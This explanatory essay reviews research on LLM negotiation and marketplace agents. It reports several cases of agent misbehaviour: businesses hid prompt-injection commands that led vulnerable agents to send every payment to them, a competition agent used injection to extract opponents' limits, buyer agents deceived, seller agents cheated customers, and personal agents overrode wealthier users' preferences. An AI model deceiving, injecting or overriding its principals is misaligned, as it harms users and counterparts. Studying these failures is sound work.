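When failed talks were included, warmer agents won more for themselves, created more joint value in contract negotiations and left their counterparts more satisfied. More dominant agents won more in price negotiations. But in talks that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points in contract negotiations, while more dominant agents earned more. Warmer agents did well overall because they reached deals more often. The fair agents that negotiated with people over books, hats and balls showed a similar pattern.

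All these links between an agent's style and its results are correlations. The contestants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who asked for warmth may also have known more about negotiation or written clearer instructions. The analysis adjusted only for warmth and dominance, so it can't rule out these other explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that agents that expressed gratitude and asked questions reached more deals, but cause and effect could run the other way, because agents may express more gratitude when talks are going well. To show that warmth causes better results, researchers would have to randomly assign it to agents with otherwise identical instructions.

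The satisfaction scores came from the agents on the other side, not from people. In a separate check, such scores correlated with human ratings at 0.576, so they reflect human reactions only roughly.

A warm agent isn't necessarily fair, since it can thank its counterpart and still take most of the money. In contract negotiations, the agent that earned the most points prepared carefully and hid its reasoning, and it left its counterparts more satisfied than all but one other agent did. Their satisfaction may have been justified, since this agent was also among the best at creating joint value, but it doesn't show how evenly the agent divided that value.

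### How agents choose among offers

Most shoppers compare several sellers before they bargain with one. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. Agents for 100 invented customers look for a meal or a contractor, and agents for 300 invented businesses make them offers. A customer's gain is

gain = value × fit − price

The fit is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items requested. If those items usually cost $20, their value is $40, so a customer who pays $20 at a suitable restaurant gains $20. If the restaurant lacks the parking she asked for, she loses the $20 she paid.

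The best models came close to the highest possible total gain when the market gave them the three most suitable businesses. They did less well when they had to search for themselves. When the list of search results grew from 3 restaurants to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

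Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. A customer loses out if a better offer arrives later. This bias also encourages businesses to compete on speed instead of price or quality.

Some businesses in the simulation used false claims to win customers, such as invented awards, fake reviews and scare stories about rivals. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and hidden commands often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. All these agents had instructions to get their customers the best result, so their failures came from poor judgement rather than concern for the other side.

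Bansal and colleagues measured only what customers gained. If a customer overpays by $5, the business earns $5 more, but the measure counts only the customer's loss. The results therefore can't show whether deals were fair to both sides. The agents also had no memory of earlier purchases, so businesses didn't lose repeat customers by being dishonest.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a failure that users would find harder to notice. In 325,000 experiments with 13 models, personal agents inferred how wealthy their users were and adjusted their recommendations without being told to. In most cases, they overrode wealthier users' preferences and recommended more expensive products, which would cost those users more without being fairer to anyone. Hiding individual details didn't solve the problem, because other personal information also revealed wealth.

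### Measuring what both sides gain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that an agent on Alibaba's marketplace Xianyu bargains for individual sellers. The paper's figures for what each side gains come from a simulation in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 9,840 supply contracts. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect.

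Stronger models created more value and made fewer serious mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. A simple check of expected profit before signing could prevent most of these losses.

How buyer and seller split the gains depended more on which company made the model. When a model negotiated against itself, the buyer received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model was also the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27%. Project Deal, which suggests that upgrading an agent reliably improves its terms, compared two models from the same company. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), larger models also bargained better within Google's Gemini series,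 but not consistently across all the models tested.

In the supply negotiations, Liang and Xu told the agents how quickly a deal would lose value with each round of delay, and the rate they gave explained 90% of the variation in shares that their experiment produced. A company could therefore gain by telling its agent to act as if delay reduced the deal's value less than it really does, though the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. A vague request to bargain hard, as in Project Deal, may achieve much less than a precise instruction.

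Unlike these trials, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compared fair agents with self-interested ones. It simulated markets where customers can't judge what they need, such as a driver taking a faulty car to a mechanic. GPT-5.1 agents played four sellers and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and solving it was worth 10. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both.

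If all sellers use the cheap treatment every time and charge 3, half of the customers gain 7 and the other half lose 3, for an average gain of 2, and the seller earns 1 per customer. If sellers are instead honest, treating every problem properly and charging 3 or 7, customers gain 5 on average and the seller still earns 1.

Sellers given no preference or told to be self-interested tried to cheat customers, and kept doing so over 16 rounds. Sellers told to dislike inequality almost never left a big problem unsolved, though they often used the expensive treatment when the cheap one would have been enough. Sellers told to care about the total payoff rarely cheated at all. But customers received most of the benefit, and in single-round markets these sellers attracted customers with ruinously low prices, so a business would need a better reason to choose such an agent.

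Erlei and Meub cite a 2025 study by Erlei in which people who cared about their customers could win business from selfish competitors by delegating to a language model, when customers could see the model's objective. This fits the theory that preferences work as a commitment when others can observe them. When the objective was hidden, customers trusted language models less than human experts.

### A fair agent in an unequal market

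Agents can treat each other fairly and still get unequal results for the people they represent. An Opus agent that never lies or applies pressure may still get a better price from a Haiku agent because it asks for more at the start or finds another buyer. In one version of Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers raised the price to $65. In another, Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and settled for $35, which was $30 less than Opus got.

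A stronger agent with a guilt weight could give back some of this advantage, but it would have to know what both sides gain. Its own principal would also get a worse deal, though she may have done nothing wrong by choosing a better agent. It seems more reasonable to use market rules to address large differences between agents.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes proposals to give everyone access to a basic agent and to certify agents so that people can have theirs deal only with others of similar ability. According to the paper, an easy solution is unlikely. Matching agents by ability would leave fewer potential partners for people with weak agents, and Liang and Xu found that even two copies of the same model can divide the gains unevenly. The paper adds that agents could reduce other inequalities, especially the imbalance of power between online platforms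 and their users.

Auctions and other allocation rules could also make the result depend less on haggling. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that existing technical standards let agents reach a service, pay for it and identify themselves, but don't determine who gets something that many agents want. A sealed-bid auction, for example, would give a persuasive agent fewer chances to talk a weaker one into a bad price, though it wouldn't help people who have less money to bid.

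### What competition between suppliers may reward

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that people want agents only for the results they bring. They expect customers to look for capable agents that know their preferences and act on them faithfully. Their argument suggests that demand for fair agents, which they don't discuss specifically, will come from people who care about the other side or expect fairness to earn them more. Everyone else has reason to prefer whichever agent gets the best terms.

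Customers will have trouble telling which agent that is. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to rely on benchmarks and word of mouth, so what the benchmarks measure could influence how suppliers design their agents. In the negotiation competition, one of the agents that won the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their limits. It ranked near the bottom for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall standing. It would have ranked near the top on a benchmark that counted only money. Buyers in the MERIT study also generally scored higher when they could use deception, so a supplier of honest agents might rank lower on such a benchmark.

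Copying software costs almost nothing, which should keep basic agents cheap. But if agents perform better with more computing power, Shahidi and colleagues expect prices to rise with the stakes of a deal. They also suggest suppliers may offer a limited free version and a better paid one. Customers who can't afford the paid version could then be at a disadvantage, as Haiku's users were in Project Deal. When two sides haggle only over price, extra computing power may improve one side's share without creating any value, but either side risks a worse deal if it goes without.

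Delay may also become a bargaining tactic. People usually want to finish a negotiation because their time is valuable, but an agent can bargain for weeks while taking up little of it. This weakens one of the usual reasons to compromise, although the person it represents may still need the apartment or car by a certain date.

Shahidi and colleagues say in a 2025 draft that which types of agent will prevail is an open question. The answer may depend partly on who provides the agents. A platform that supplies its customers' agents has an incentive to make them favour its preferred sellers. Such an agent might accept a seller's first price and seem considerate while serving the platform at the customer's expense.
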